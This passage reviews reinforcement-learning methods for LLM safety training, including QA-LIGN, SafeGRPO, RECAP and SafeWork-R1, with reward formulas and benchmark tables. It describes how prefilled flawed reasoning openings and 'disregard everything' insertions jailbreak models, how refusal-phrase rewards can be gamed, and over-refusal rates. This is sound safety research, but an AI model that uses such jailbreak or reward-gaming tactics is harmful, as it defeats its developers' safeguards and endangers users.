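QA-LIGN clearly outperforms DPO at the same number of steps. Compared with the longer DPO run, it does about as well on the simpler benchmarks, worse on HarmBench and better on over-refusal. Its GSM8K accuracy rose by about 4 points over the starting model, nearly the same gain as with the longer DPO run. More than half of the HarmBench attacks still succeed, so none of these models is robust.

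The number of steps is a misleading measure of training compute. The longer DPO run used smaller batches and processed only about twice as many examples. QA-LIGN has a judge answer 167 questions about two texts for each of five rollouts on 16 prompts, which comes to 26,720 judge calls per step. Training took 8 to 12 hours on eight H200 GPUs, and most of that time went to grading.

QA-LIGN's low rate of over-refusal is its most interesting result, because it trained on harmful prompts alone, a condition under which TARS collapsed into refusal. A flat refusal probably earns poor grades on QA-LIGN's questions about helpfulness and constructive alternatives, so training reinforces it less. But the main comparison has no GRPO run in which the same judge gives a single overall score, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the 167 questions and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

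### SafeGRPO's labels for images and text

An image and a question can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) train models to judge the image, the text and the combination separately. They had GPT-5 rate about 3,000 image-and-text pairs from 0 to 10 on all three, and kept only pairs with clear ratings and high confidence.

The prompt leads the model through five steps: describe the image, label it safe or unsafe, label the text, label the combination, and summarise the reasoning. The model should then refuse if it has labelled the combination unsafe. The reward is

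$$R = V_f \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}),$$

where $V_f$ is again 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise. If the label for the combination is wrong, both other terms are zero. If it is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right, and $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model refuses or answers as it should.

When the combination is unsafe, a model that gets every label right and refuses receives a reward of 1. If it mislabels the image but refuses, it receives 0.875. If it gets every label right but answers, it receives 0.5. If it labels the combination safe but refuses, it receives 0, even though refusing was correct. This scheme ties the refusal to the stated judgement, which AlphaAlign's reward does not do.

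Rong and colleagues applied GRPO to two Qwen3-VL thinking models without a warm start. They compared the results with VLGuard, which uses SFT on safety instructions for images, and Think-in-Safety, which uses SFT on safety reasoning. Safety scores run from 0 to 100, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. SIUO contains image-text pairs that are dangerous only in combination, and MOSSBench contains harmless requests that may look risky. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

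| Model and training | Jailbreak safety | SIUO safety | MOSSBench refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 90.6 | 89.9 | 27.0% | 76.3% |
| 4B, VLGuard | 96.9 | 90.4 | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 4B, Think-in-Safety | 97.9 | 91.3 | 68.7% | 58.7% |
| 4B, SafeGRPO | 99.2 | 93.9 | 24.3% | 78.1% |
| 8B, untrained | 89.3 | 86.5 | 21.0% | 78.0% |
| 8B, VLGuard | 97.0 | 90.5 | 95.0% | 16.9% |
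| 8B, Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 88.8 | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| 8B, SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 94.3 | 20.0% | 78.8% |

The safety gains over SFT are small, but the differences in over-refusal and general ability are very large. The last column probably exaggerates SFT's damage to reasoning. On POPE, a yes-or-no test, the two VLGuard models scored 16.6% and 19.2%, far below chance. SafeGRPO notes that VLGuard training made the models abandon the expected answer format. These are weak baselines, and a fairer one would be trained on correct traces for SafeGRPO's own 3,000 pairs, including the harmless ones.

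In an ablation on the larger model, training with only the label reward or only the behaviour reward produced lower safety scores than training with both.

### What the rules miss

Using a phrase list to detect refusals can misclassify answers that share wording with a refusal but aren't one. AlphaAlign's list includes "I cannot" and "I am not", and a match anywhere in the answer can count. Harmful instructions that contain "I cannot stress this enough" could pass as a refusal, while a useful reply to a benign question could lose reward for beginning "I am not a doctor, but". SafeGRPO's list includes "unsafe", so a model that correctly warns that a mushroom in a photograph is unsafe to eat may be marked as having refused.

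AlphaAlign's rules also treat every response as either a refusal or compliance. One of its published examples asks for outrageous, humorous strategies in a fictional exam-cheating contest. The SCoT model replies with a list of mostly silly ideas, such as sending the answers by paper plane, and the AlphaAlign model refuses. The researchers count the refusal in AlphaAlign's favour. A reader might prefer a response that plays along with the joke but leaves out anything usable, but AlphaAlign would reward it no more than a real guide to cheating. OpenAI's safe-completion training can reward such a response because it scores safety and helpfulness by degree. QA-LIGN can too, in principle, through its graded questions.

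Most of these rewards do not depend on how the model reached its decision. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) calls such training "answer-centric". SafeGRPO also checks the labels inside the trace, but it does not reward the sentences between them, and a model can sometimes guess a two-way label correctly. Scoring the whole trace requires a judge that can read it. SAVeR² used GPT-4o as the judge and raised the share of safe traces on the 7-billion-parameter model from 24.6% to 77.9%, while AIME accuracy stayed at 56.7%. Without the part of its reward that checks for a risk assessment in the trace, its combined score for traces and answers on BSA fell from about 78 to 52.

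Using a language model as the judge reintroduces the errors of a learned reward. In QA-LIGN, the same 8-billion-parameter model answers all 167 checks, so a writing style that causes a wrong answer on one check may well do so on many. This weakens Dineen and colleagues' argument that a policy would have to get around 167 separate checks to exploit the method. Errors also depend on the judge's size. When Mu and colleagues compared judges of four sizes, accuracy on their true-or-false statements rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. The smaller judges also led to more over-refusal in the trained model.

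### Teaching safety reasoning or drawing it out

AlphaAlign argues that a language model already understands safety from its pretraining data, and that reinforcement learning only has to reward it for using that understanding. Its main results can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, which is that the training may mostly have taught models that already refused plain harmful requests to refuse disguised ones too. All three models had been through their developers' safety training, and the original Qwen2.5-3B already resisted 99% of AdvBench's plain requests. SafeGRPO's results have the same limitation, because its starting models scored around 90 on safety before SafeGRPO training.

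AlphaAlign-Zero is a better test. The researchers trained the base Qwen2.5-3B model with only the safety reward, and the result was safer than Qwen's official instruction-tuned version. Over-refusal fell during training, so the model was getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as refusing more. This is good evidence that developers can get safe answers without safety traces, but it does not show that the behaviour was new. The template included instructions for handling unsafe requests, and the researchers compiled their list of refusal phrases from what the models wrote before training, so the reward had existing refusals to reinforce.

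QA-LIGN instead starts with a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. After the warm start, 81% of AdvBench requests still succeeded, and 100 steps of GRPO reduced this to 34%. Reinforcement learning therefore produced most of the reduction. But the model was built from Meta's safety-trained Llama, and later fine-tuning may have suppressed its original safety behaviour without erasing it. The 500 warm-start examples also contained safe revisions written by a safety-trained model.

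The distilled R1 models have no documented safety training of their own, and AlphaAlign made their answers safer but not their traces. If the reward had elicited a latent ability to reason about harm, the traces should have improved too, so it seems to have elicited refusal instead. Supervised traces from STAR-1 improved the reasoning more, at least on BSA. OpenAI's ablations suggest that a supervised stage can also reduce unnecessary refusals. When Mu and colleagues skipped SFT on ideal responses and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model was still safe but refused more harmless requests.

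## Safety and capability rewards in one run in RECAP and SafeWork-R1

RECAP and SafeWork-R1 both mix reasoning tasks with safety prompts in one reinforcement learning run and reward the model on both. Most of the recipes above never reward the model for solving a mathematics problem, so a KL penalty or a short run may limit the damage to its reasoning, but nothing in the training improves it. RECAP, from researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM, trains distilled R1 models. SafeWork-R1, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trains a 72-billion-parameter model that also accepts images.

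### Flawed openings

RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) addresses the problem, which Yamaguchi and colleagues found with single sentences, that the opening of a trace can decide the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer openings by having models continue from the first 200 words of traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, the least safe of its family. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Good openings made weak models safer. The 7-billion-parameter model's share rose from 35.9% to 63.6% when it continued from the larger model's traces.

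RECAP starts some training rollouts from bad openings and gives a high reward only if the model still reaches a good answer. The researchers prepared two kinds:

- **For harmful prompts**, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model wrote five traces each. Llama Guard checked them, and the researchers kept one that it classified as unsafe. If it classified none as unsafe, they kept the one it considered least likely to be safe.
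- **For harmless prompts**, they fine-tuned the same model on the safety-only part of STAR-1, which made it overcautious, and collected its traces that leaned towards refusal.

RECAP cuts each trace to its first 500 words and uses these openings on half of the safety-related prompts and none of the mathematics prompts.

In one published example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, and the reasoning trace opens with a decision to refuse. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning goes on to refuse. The RECAP model starts from the same sentence but then considers legitimate ways to manage processes and gives a useful answer.

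The researchers prepare the openings before training, so unlike Self-ReSET's stored openings, these can't track the policy's changing mistakes. The source of the openings seems to matter little, since a Qwen3-4B policy did about as well with openings from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as with those from the distilled R1 model.

### RECAP's rewards and algorithm

Three fifths of the 5,000 training prompts are mathematics:

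| Prompts | Number | Source | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | BeaverTails | Continuous safety score from Granite Guardian, IBM's safety guard |
| Harmless but risky-sounding | 1,000 | STAR-1 | 0 for refusal, 0.5 if unclear, 1 for compliance, judged by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model |
| Mathematics | 3,000 | GSM8K and MATH | Whether the final answer is correct |

The two safety-related rewards depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so RECAP does not score the trace directly.

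The algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Let $\ell$ be the length of the supplied opening in tokens, or zero if there is none, and let $n_i$ be the number of tokens that the policy itself writes in rollout $i$. With $\rho_{i,t}$ as the probability ratio for a single token and $A_i$ as the usual group advantage, RECAP maximises the average of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t>\ell}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big).$$

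The inner sum includes only tokens after the opening, so training never makes the flawed text itself more likely. The upper clipping limit is looser than the lower one, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. There is no KL penalty. DAPO also discards any prompt whose rollouts all score zero or all score above a threshold.

This last rule suggests one reason why flawed openings help. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model answers about 97% of StrongREJECT prompts safely, or 79% when the trace starts with a flawed opening. Suppose a training prompt has the same odds and the 16 rollouts are independent. All 16 will then be safe about 60% of the time without an opening, which leaves nothing to compare, but only about 2% of the time with a flawed one.

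An ablation fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the unsafe openings with safe ones from STAR-1, the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak dropped from 89.5% to 33.9%, below the 63.4% for training without openings. A model that starts from a safe opening can earn the reward just by continuing it. The model was also less safe on WildJailbreak when every harmful prompt had an unsafe opening than when three quarters did, probably because it got no practice at starting well on its own.

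Training takes one pass through the prompts, on 32 A100 graphics cards for the 8-billion-parameter model and 64 for the 14-billion one.

### RECAP against SFT, DPO and plain reinforcement learning

The RECAP paper compares RECAP with DAPO and SFT on two distilled R1 models, using the same 5,000 prompts for each method. Higher is better in every column below. The first column shows how often a model answers safely on StrongREJECT when its reasoning trace starts with a flawed opening. Fortress contains 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. The XSTest column shows how often a model answers safe prompts helpfully.

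| Model and training | Flawed opening | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 45.1% | 24.4% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| 8B, STAR-1 SFT | 59.4% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 81.8% |
| 8B, SFT on the same prompts | 57.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| 8B, Backtracking | 67.5% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| 8B, DAPO | 79.2% | 72.9% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
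| 8B, RECAP | 98.7% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |
| 14B, untrained | 49.2% | 34.4% | 57.9% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| 14B, STAR-1 SFT | 59.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| 14B, SFT on the same prompts | 59.1% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| 14B, DAPO | 80.5% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| 14B, RECAP | 98.1% | 91.7% | 80.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% |

Plain reinforcement learning with DAPO did not clearly beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DAPO did much better on undisguised StrongREJECT prompts, where the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 96.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% after SFT. On WildJailbreak, DAPO led by one point for the smaller model and eight for the larger. On Fortress, it did worse than SFT for both models and trailed STAR-1 by about 10 points. The flawed openings account for most of RECAP's advantage on jailbreaks, but even with them its lead over STAR-1 on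 Fortress almost disappears at 14 billion parameters.

There is no straightforward comparison with DPO because the only baseline that uses it, Backtracking, combines it with SFT. Backtracking teaches the model to output a special reset token and start again when a response goes wrong. It resisted jailbreaks about as well as STAR-1 and refused more harmless requests than any other method in the table.

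RECAP's effect on over-refusal is less certain than the 8-billion-parameter results suggest. On that model, it leads DAPO by 14 points on XSTest, but by only 6 when both use a yes-or-no safety reward. It has no lead on the 14-billion-parameter model. In the ablations, which left out the mathematics prompts, DAPO alone scored 90.4%. RECAP had a large lead on Qwen3-4B (91.0% against 72.1%), so it seems to help in some settings, but DAPO's baseline score varies widely between them.

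The safety results are more robust. Granite Guardian supplied the training reward, but GPT-4o judged most of the tests, so RECAP's gains do not come merely from fitting the model that rewarded it. Human annotators also rated 92.8% of a sample of RECAP's responses safe, compared with 82.0% of DAPO's. In another test, Peng and colleagues let each model finish reasoning, told it to disregard everything so far, and inserted the flawed opening again. After three rounds, 97.4% of RECAP's answers were safe, compared with 69.7% of DAPO's. RECAP was also safer against GCG and attacks that disguise a request as code, none of which appeared in training.

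RECAP also seems to change the traces. On WildJailbreak, without a supplied opening, 74.2% of its traces included some self-correction, versus 43.9% for DAPO. This measure doesn't show how much harmful detail a trace contains before the model corrects itself.

### SafeWork-R1's three verifiers

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) relies on three trained scoring models, which it calls verifiers, alongside rule-based checks.

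The safety verifier is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that judges responses to text and images. Annotators sorted its training examples into six classes: safe with a refusal, safe with a warning, safe without risk, unsafe, unnecessary refusal, and illogical. These classes let the verifier learn to distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones.

The value verifier classifies a response as "good" or "bad" by human values, and its score is the probability it assigns to "good". Its training set has 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of scenario. When the prompt was malicious, a response counted as good only if it also guided the conversation in a constructive direction.

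The knowledge verifier scores answers to questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. An ordinary correctness check rewards lucky guesses, so the researchers trained this verifier to score answers higher when they are both correct and confident. They estimated confidence by sampling a model repeatedly and checking whether its answers agreed. Both wrong answers and correct answers with low confidence count as negative examples.

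### Four stages of training

The main model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is instruction-tuned but not trained for long reasoning. Its training has four stages:

1. **Supervised start.** The model learns from long traces on mathematics, logic and visual problems, many of them distilled from stronger models. This warm start teaches general reasoning rather than safety.
2. **Joint reinforcement learning.** A first phase rewards general ability alone. A second rewards safety, values and general ability together.
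3. **Efficient reasoning.** Further reinforcement learning favours shorter responses on general tasks and continues to use the verifiers on safety and value prompts.
4. **Search.** The model learns to look up information and to report how confident it is in its answer.

Within the second stage, safety training comes later, alongside continued training on general tasks, because the laboratory had observed that safety tends to fade when a model goes on to train on complex reasoning. The reward is a weighted sum of four parts, which cover attention to relevant details in an image, helpfulness, format, and the task itself. The weights are similar so that no part dominates.

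The algorithm for this stage also limits drift differently from GRPO. It penalizes distance from the policy that generated the current rollouts, whereas GRPO penalizes distance from a fixed reference model. The policy can therefore move a long way over the whole run, as long as it moves gradually.

In the third stage, the algorithm splits the responses to each general prompt into a shorter half and a longer half. It slightly raises the advantage of the shorter responses and slightly lowers that of the longer ones. If every response earns a reward of 1, the adjustment is 0.025 in each direction. The laboratory reports that this stage also improved safety and values, but shows the comparison only in a chart.

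### How much the reinforcement learning added

The finished 72-billion-parameter model improved on its base model in both safety and reasoning. Its average over four safety tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, and it accepted 99.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 91.2%. Its average on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 68.9%, mostly because accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 40.4% to 59.9%. The base model had never learned to write long reasoning traces, so the initial supervised training could explain much of this gain.

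Scores after each stage would help separate the causes. Shanghai AI Lab plots safety and capability at successive checkpoints, and both rise, but it gives no table of these results. A variant built on the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model is more informative. That base model had already learned long reasoning through distillation, so the researchers skipped the supervised start and applied only the second and third stages.

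| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful responses | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| XSTest, safe prompts accepted | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| MATH500 | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 67.1% | 74.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.9% | 50.5% |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated harmful responses on these two tests without increasing over-refusal, and its effect on reasoning was mixed to positive. But the laboratory did not train the same model with SFT on the same safety prompts, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

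Some of the other evidence is partly circular, because the safety verifier that supplied rewards in training also judged the jailbreak tests on the main model. By that measure, the share of harmless responses in multi-turn attacks rose from 60.6% to 90.2%. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not given a high harm score.

After training, a guided search at inference raised the verifier's score on 1,000 internal safety prompts from 77.1 to 93.8. As in STAIR, process reward models guide the search, here by choosing among four continuations at each step. The test limited responses to 2,048 tokens.

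The two projects differ in what others can reuse. The SafeWork-R1 weights are public in the AI45Research repository on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. In the technical report, the SafeWork-R1 team promises to open-source the training platform later but does not commit to releasing the training data or verifiers. For RECAP, Peng and colleagues link to a code repository, and their prompts come from public datasets.

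### The mathematics confound

Both papers present stable or rising reasoning scores as evidence that safety training need not damage reasoning. But when a run includes mathematics prompts, gains from those prompts can hide a loss from safety training. Suppose a model scores 80% before training, would reach 88% with mathematics prompts alone, and reaches 84% with safety prompts added. Safety training has then lowered the score by four points, even though the model finishes four points above where it started.

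Measuring the safety tax, the loss in reasoning performance from safety training, requires a run on the mathematics prompts alone, with the same number of mathematics examples and updates as the mixed run. The difference in reasoning performance between the two runs is the tax when reasoning is also rewarded. A run on the safety prompts alone would show the tax without a reasoning reward to limit it. Comparing that run's safety results with the mixed run's would also show whether mathematics training changes safety.

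RECAP's main comparison is with DAPO, which uses the same mathematics prompts, so the difference between them shows how flawed openings affect reasoning. They made very little difference on the easier tests. Over three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied on GSM8K and RECAP led by 1.3 points on MATH500. The researchers do not claim to know what causes the improvement.

These tests may be too easy to show a tax. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% on MATH500 after SFT on SafeChain, which contains only safety data, and 88.8% after DAPO with 3,000 mathematics prompts. Because the model did just as well without mathematics in the SFT data, its scores give little evidence of whether mathematics rewards protected its mathematical ability.

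On AIME, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1% over the same three runs, DAPO 64.5% and RECAP 72.2%. DAPO lost almost seven points, or about two problems, even though most of its training was mathematics. The safety prompts could have caused the loss, but so could the mathematics training, because reinforcement learning can make a model's attempts less varied and AIME here counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. The 14-billion-parameter model showed no such loss.

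Tests of skills outside the training mix would also help. SafeWork-R1's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The laboratory says this drop is not significant, but it is larger than the model's average gain on the five reasoning benchmarks. Without scores for each stage, readers cannot tell whether safety training, long traces or the push for shorter responses caused the drop.

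Neither paper reports the full set of runs. SafeWork-R1's first reinforcement learning phase trains only general ability, so its checkpoint would be a natural starting point for two further runs on the same general tasks, one with safety prompts added and one without. RECAP's ablations already include models trained only on the safety and over-refusal prompts, but the paper gives no mathematics scores for them.

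## Supervised training and reinforcement learning on the same STAR-1 prompts

RECAP and SafeWork-R1 train on reasoning tasks and safety together, which makes it hard to tell how much the safety training harms reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) trains reasoning models on the same STAR-1 safety prompts by SFT and by reinforcement learning. Neither run includes mathematics, so any change in mathematics scores comes from the safety training.

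The researchers, from Michigan State University and IBM Research, conclude that reinforcement learning makes models safer than SFT does and preserves reasoning better. Their figures show a modest advantage in safety. The advantage in reasoning is large only against the weaker SFT datasets.

### Three models and one set of prompts

The study covers the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model that combines transformer and Mamba layers. The supervised runs used STAR-1, SafeChain or R2D-R1, the reasoning traces used for R2D. Another run applied R2D's contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), which gives extra weight to choosing the right safety label for each step. Training lasted five epochs on STAR-1 but only one on each of the other two datasets, because they are larger and training for longer damaged reasoning.

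The reinforcement learning run used STAR-1's prompts without its DeepSeek-R1 traces. The policy generated its own responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on general preferences, scored each trace and answer together. A general preference model can distinguish a considerate refusal from a curt one. In one published example, a user wants to do something bad to a classmate, and the trained model declines and suggests talking to a friend, relative or counsellor.

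Two benchmarks measure safety. AttaQ contains adversarial questions in seven categories of harm, and a second preference model scores the responses from 0 to 1. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) covers 314 categories of risk taken from regulations and policies. GPT-4o scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1, and any refusal gets a 1. The main result is the share of responses that score 1.

### How REINFORCE++ differs from GRPO

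The training algorithm was REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an alternative to GRPO. Like GRPO, it needs no second network to estimate the baseline. But it compares each rollout with the whole training batch, which may contain a thousand or more responses, rather than with other rollouts for the same prompt, so it can work with a single rollout per prompt.

REINFORCE++ also puts the KL penalty inside the reward. For token $t$ of a response with reward $r$ and length $T$, it first computes

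$$A_t = r - \beta \sum_{u=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_u \mid x, y_{<u})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid x, y_{<u})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response. It then subtracts the mean of these values over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. The update uses the same clipping as GRPO.

The table compares the two on an invented batch of two prompts with four answers each, ignoring the KL penalty. A safe answer gets a reward of 1 and an unsafe one gets 0. The mean reward over the batch is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

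| Prompt | Rewards | GRPO advantages | REINFORCE++ advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful request | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 for all | −0.77 for all |
| Plain harmful request | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 for safe, −1.73 for unsafe | +1.29 for safe, −0.77 for unsafe |

GRPO gets no training signal from the disguised request. REINFORCE++ makes all four unsafe answers less likely, although it has no safe answer to reinforce in their place. However, its advantages partly reflect how easy a prompt is. Safe answers to the plain request get a large boost because the unsafe answers to the disguised request lower the batch mean. A variant of REINFORCE++ subtracts each prompt's own mean first and uses the batch only for the standard deviation. This removes the effect, but the answers to the disguised request again get zero advantage, as in GRPO.

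Hu and colleagues object to GRPO mainly because a small group gives an unreliable standard deviation. They write that the advantage "explodes" when rewards are nearly identical. This is too strong, because the group size limits the advantage, but TARS's 0.1 tolerance reduces the same weakness. In one test, they trained on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO scored 0.4% on the new problems and REINFORCE++ scored 40%. In ordinary preference training, REINFORCE++ with one rollout per prompt matched GRPO with four (46.7 against 46.8 on a chat benchmark).

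Jia and colleagues did not run GRPO, so their study can't show whether the choice of algorithm mattered for safety.

### What each method gained

Higher is better in every column. The last three columns are percentages.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 7B, untrained | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 39.6 | 29.4 |
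| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 28.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 36.0 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 39.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
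| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.5 | 68.3 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

Reinforcement learning was the safest method on both models. It led supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on STAR-1 by 0.07 on AIR-Bench for both models, and by 0.02 and 0.03 on AttaQ. SFT alone achieved more than four fifths of reinforcement learning's AIR-Bench improvement on the distilled model, and about three fifths on Qwen3-8B, which started safer.

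The choice of supervised data made a much bigger difference. On AIR-Bench, STAR-1 beat SafeChain by 0.34 on the distilled model and by 0.22 on Qwen3-8B. Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. Jia and colleagues attribute SafeChain's poor results to noisier, less strictly filtered data. The runs also differed in length, but STAR-1 is better suited to safety training.

The claim that SFT damages reasoning holds for R2D-R1 and SafeChain but not for STAR-1. Across the three reasoning tests in the table and MATH500, the distilled model averaged 54.5% both before and after SFT on STAR-1, and 55.9% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 67.7% to 68.1% with SFT and to 68.5% with reinforcement learning. Its GPQA results were the opposite of the paper's main claim, with accuracy falling by 1.2 points after reinforcement learning and rising slightly after SFT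 on STAR-1.

The most impressive reasoning result is the distilled model's 3.2-point gain on AIME 2024, after training that included no mathematics. The scores are not multiples of 3.3, so they must be averages over repeated attempts, which makes the gain more reliable than a single extra correct answer. But it amounts to only about one problem on a 30-problem test, and the gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.6 points.

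Qwen3-8B was safer after CPO than after plain SFT on the same traces, but the distilled model was only barely safer. The study did not run CPO on the STAR-1 prompts, so it does not compare preference training with reinforcement learning on equal terms.

### Why STAR-1 did little for Granite

SFT on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39, to 0.76, and Granite's by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but finished below the distilled model, so it must have started below 0.74 and had room to improve.

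Jia and colleagues suggest that the traces suit a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 but were a poor match for Granite. To test this, they took the 60% of tokens in each STAR-1 example to which a model assigned the lowest probability, and averaged their negative log-probabilities. A lower average means that the model assigned those tokens higher probability. The distilled model had lower averages than Granite, as predicted. They call this stronger memorisation, but familiarity with R1's style would produce the same result.

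The explanation fits Huang and colleagues' finding that traces close to a model's own style do less damage to reasoning. But if unfamiliar traces were the main obstacle, reinforcement learning should have avoided it, because the policy trains on its own responses. Reinforcement learning raised Granite's AttaQ score by only a little more than 0.05, compared with 0.02 for supervised training. The small gain suggests that something else about the model, or about the benchmark, limited both methods.

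### Exploration at words such as "wait"

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "alternatively" when they reconsider a step. Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain each version of the distilled model was at these points. They took passages of reflection that the untrained model had written, fed the same text to all three versions, and computed the entropy of the next token,

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log_2 p_{t,j},$$

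where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to a choice between eight equally likely tokens.

| Version | AttaQ | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

On mathematics, SFT reduced entropy from the equivalent of choosing among about 8.7 tokens to 6.6, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 8. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning preserves the model's ability to explore different solutions. On unsafe prompts, where they consider exploration a risk, reinforcement learning reduced entropy the most.

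The accuracy figures don't support the last step of this argument. The SFT model had the lowest entropy on AIME 2024 and still solved slightly more problems than the untrained model. Low entropy on unsafe prompts is also ambiguous, because a model can have low entropy whether it is producing a harmful continuation or a refusal. The analysis shows that the two methods changed the model differently, but not that the difference affected its reasoning.

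### Why on-policy training may forget less

Research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new, offers a broader explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it generates itself during training. When there are many ways to do a new task well, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does.

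Suppose a model must indicate whether a handwritten digit is even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Shown a 4, it answers "4" with probability 0.6, "0" with probability 0.2 and some odd digit the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, which moves the model towards its own distribution with the wrong answers removed, where "4" has probability 0.75 and "0" has 0.25. The KL divergence of this target from the original model is $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. If the supervised examples label every even digit "0", the target is also always correct, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$.

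Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first target is always the closest distribution that gives only correct answers. They also prove that repeated policy-gradient updates converge to the closest policy that solves the task, provided that rewards are 0 or 1 and the family of policies has a convenient geometry. Neural networks generally lack that geometry.

Their experiments support the idea. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They tried many hyperparameter settings for each method and used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task alone, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment based on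 the digit task, it explained 96%.

In further tests, training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that did use wrong answers produced results similar to SFT. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. These results suggest that forgetting depends more on the source of the training data than on the training algorithm.

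Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, which included two jailbreak benchmarks among its tests for lost abilities. Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on general-knowledge questions, but lost nothing after GRPO on the same questions. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

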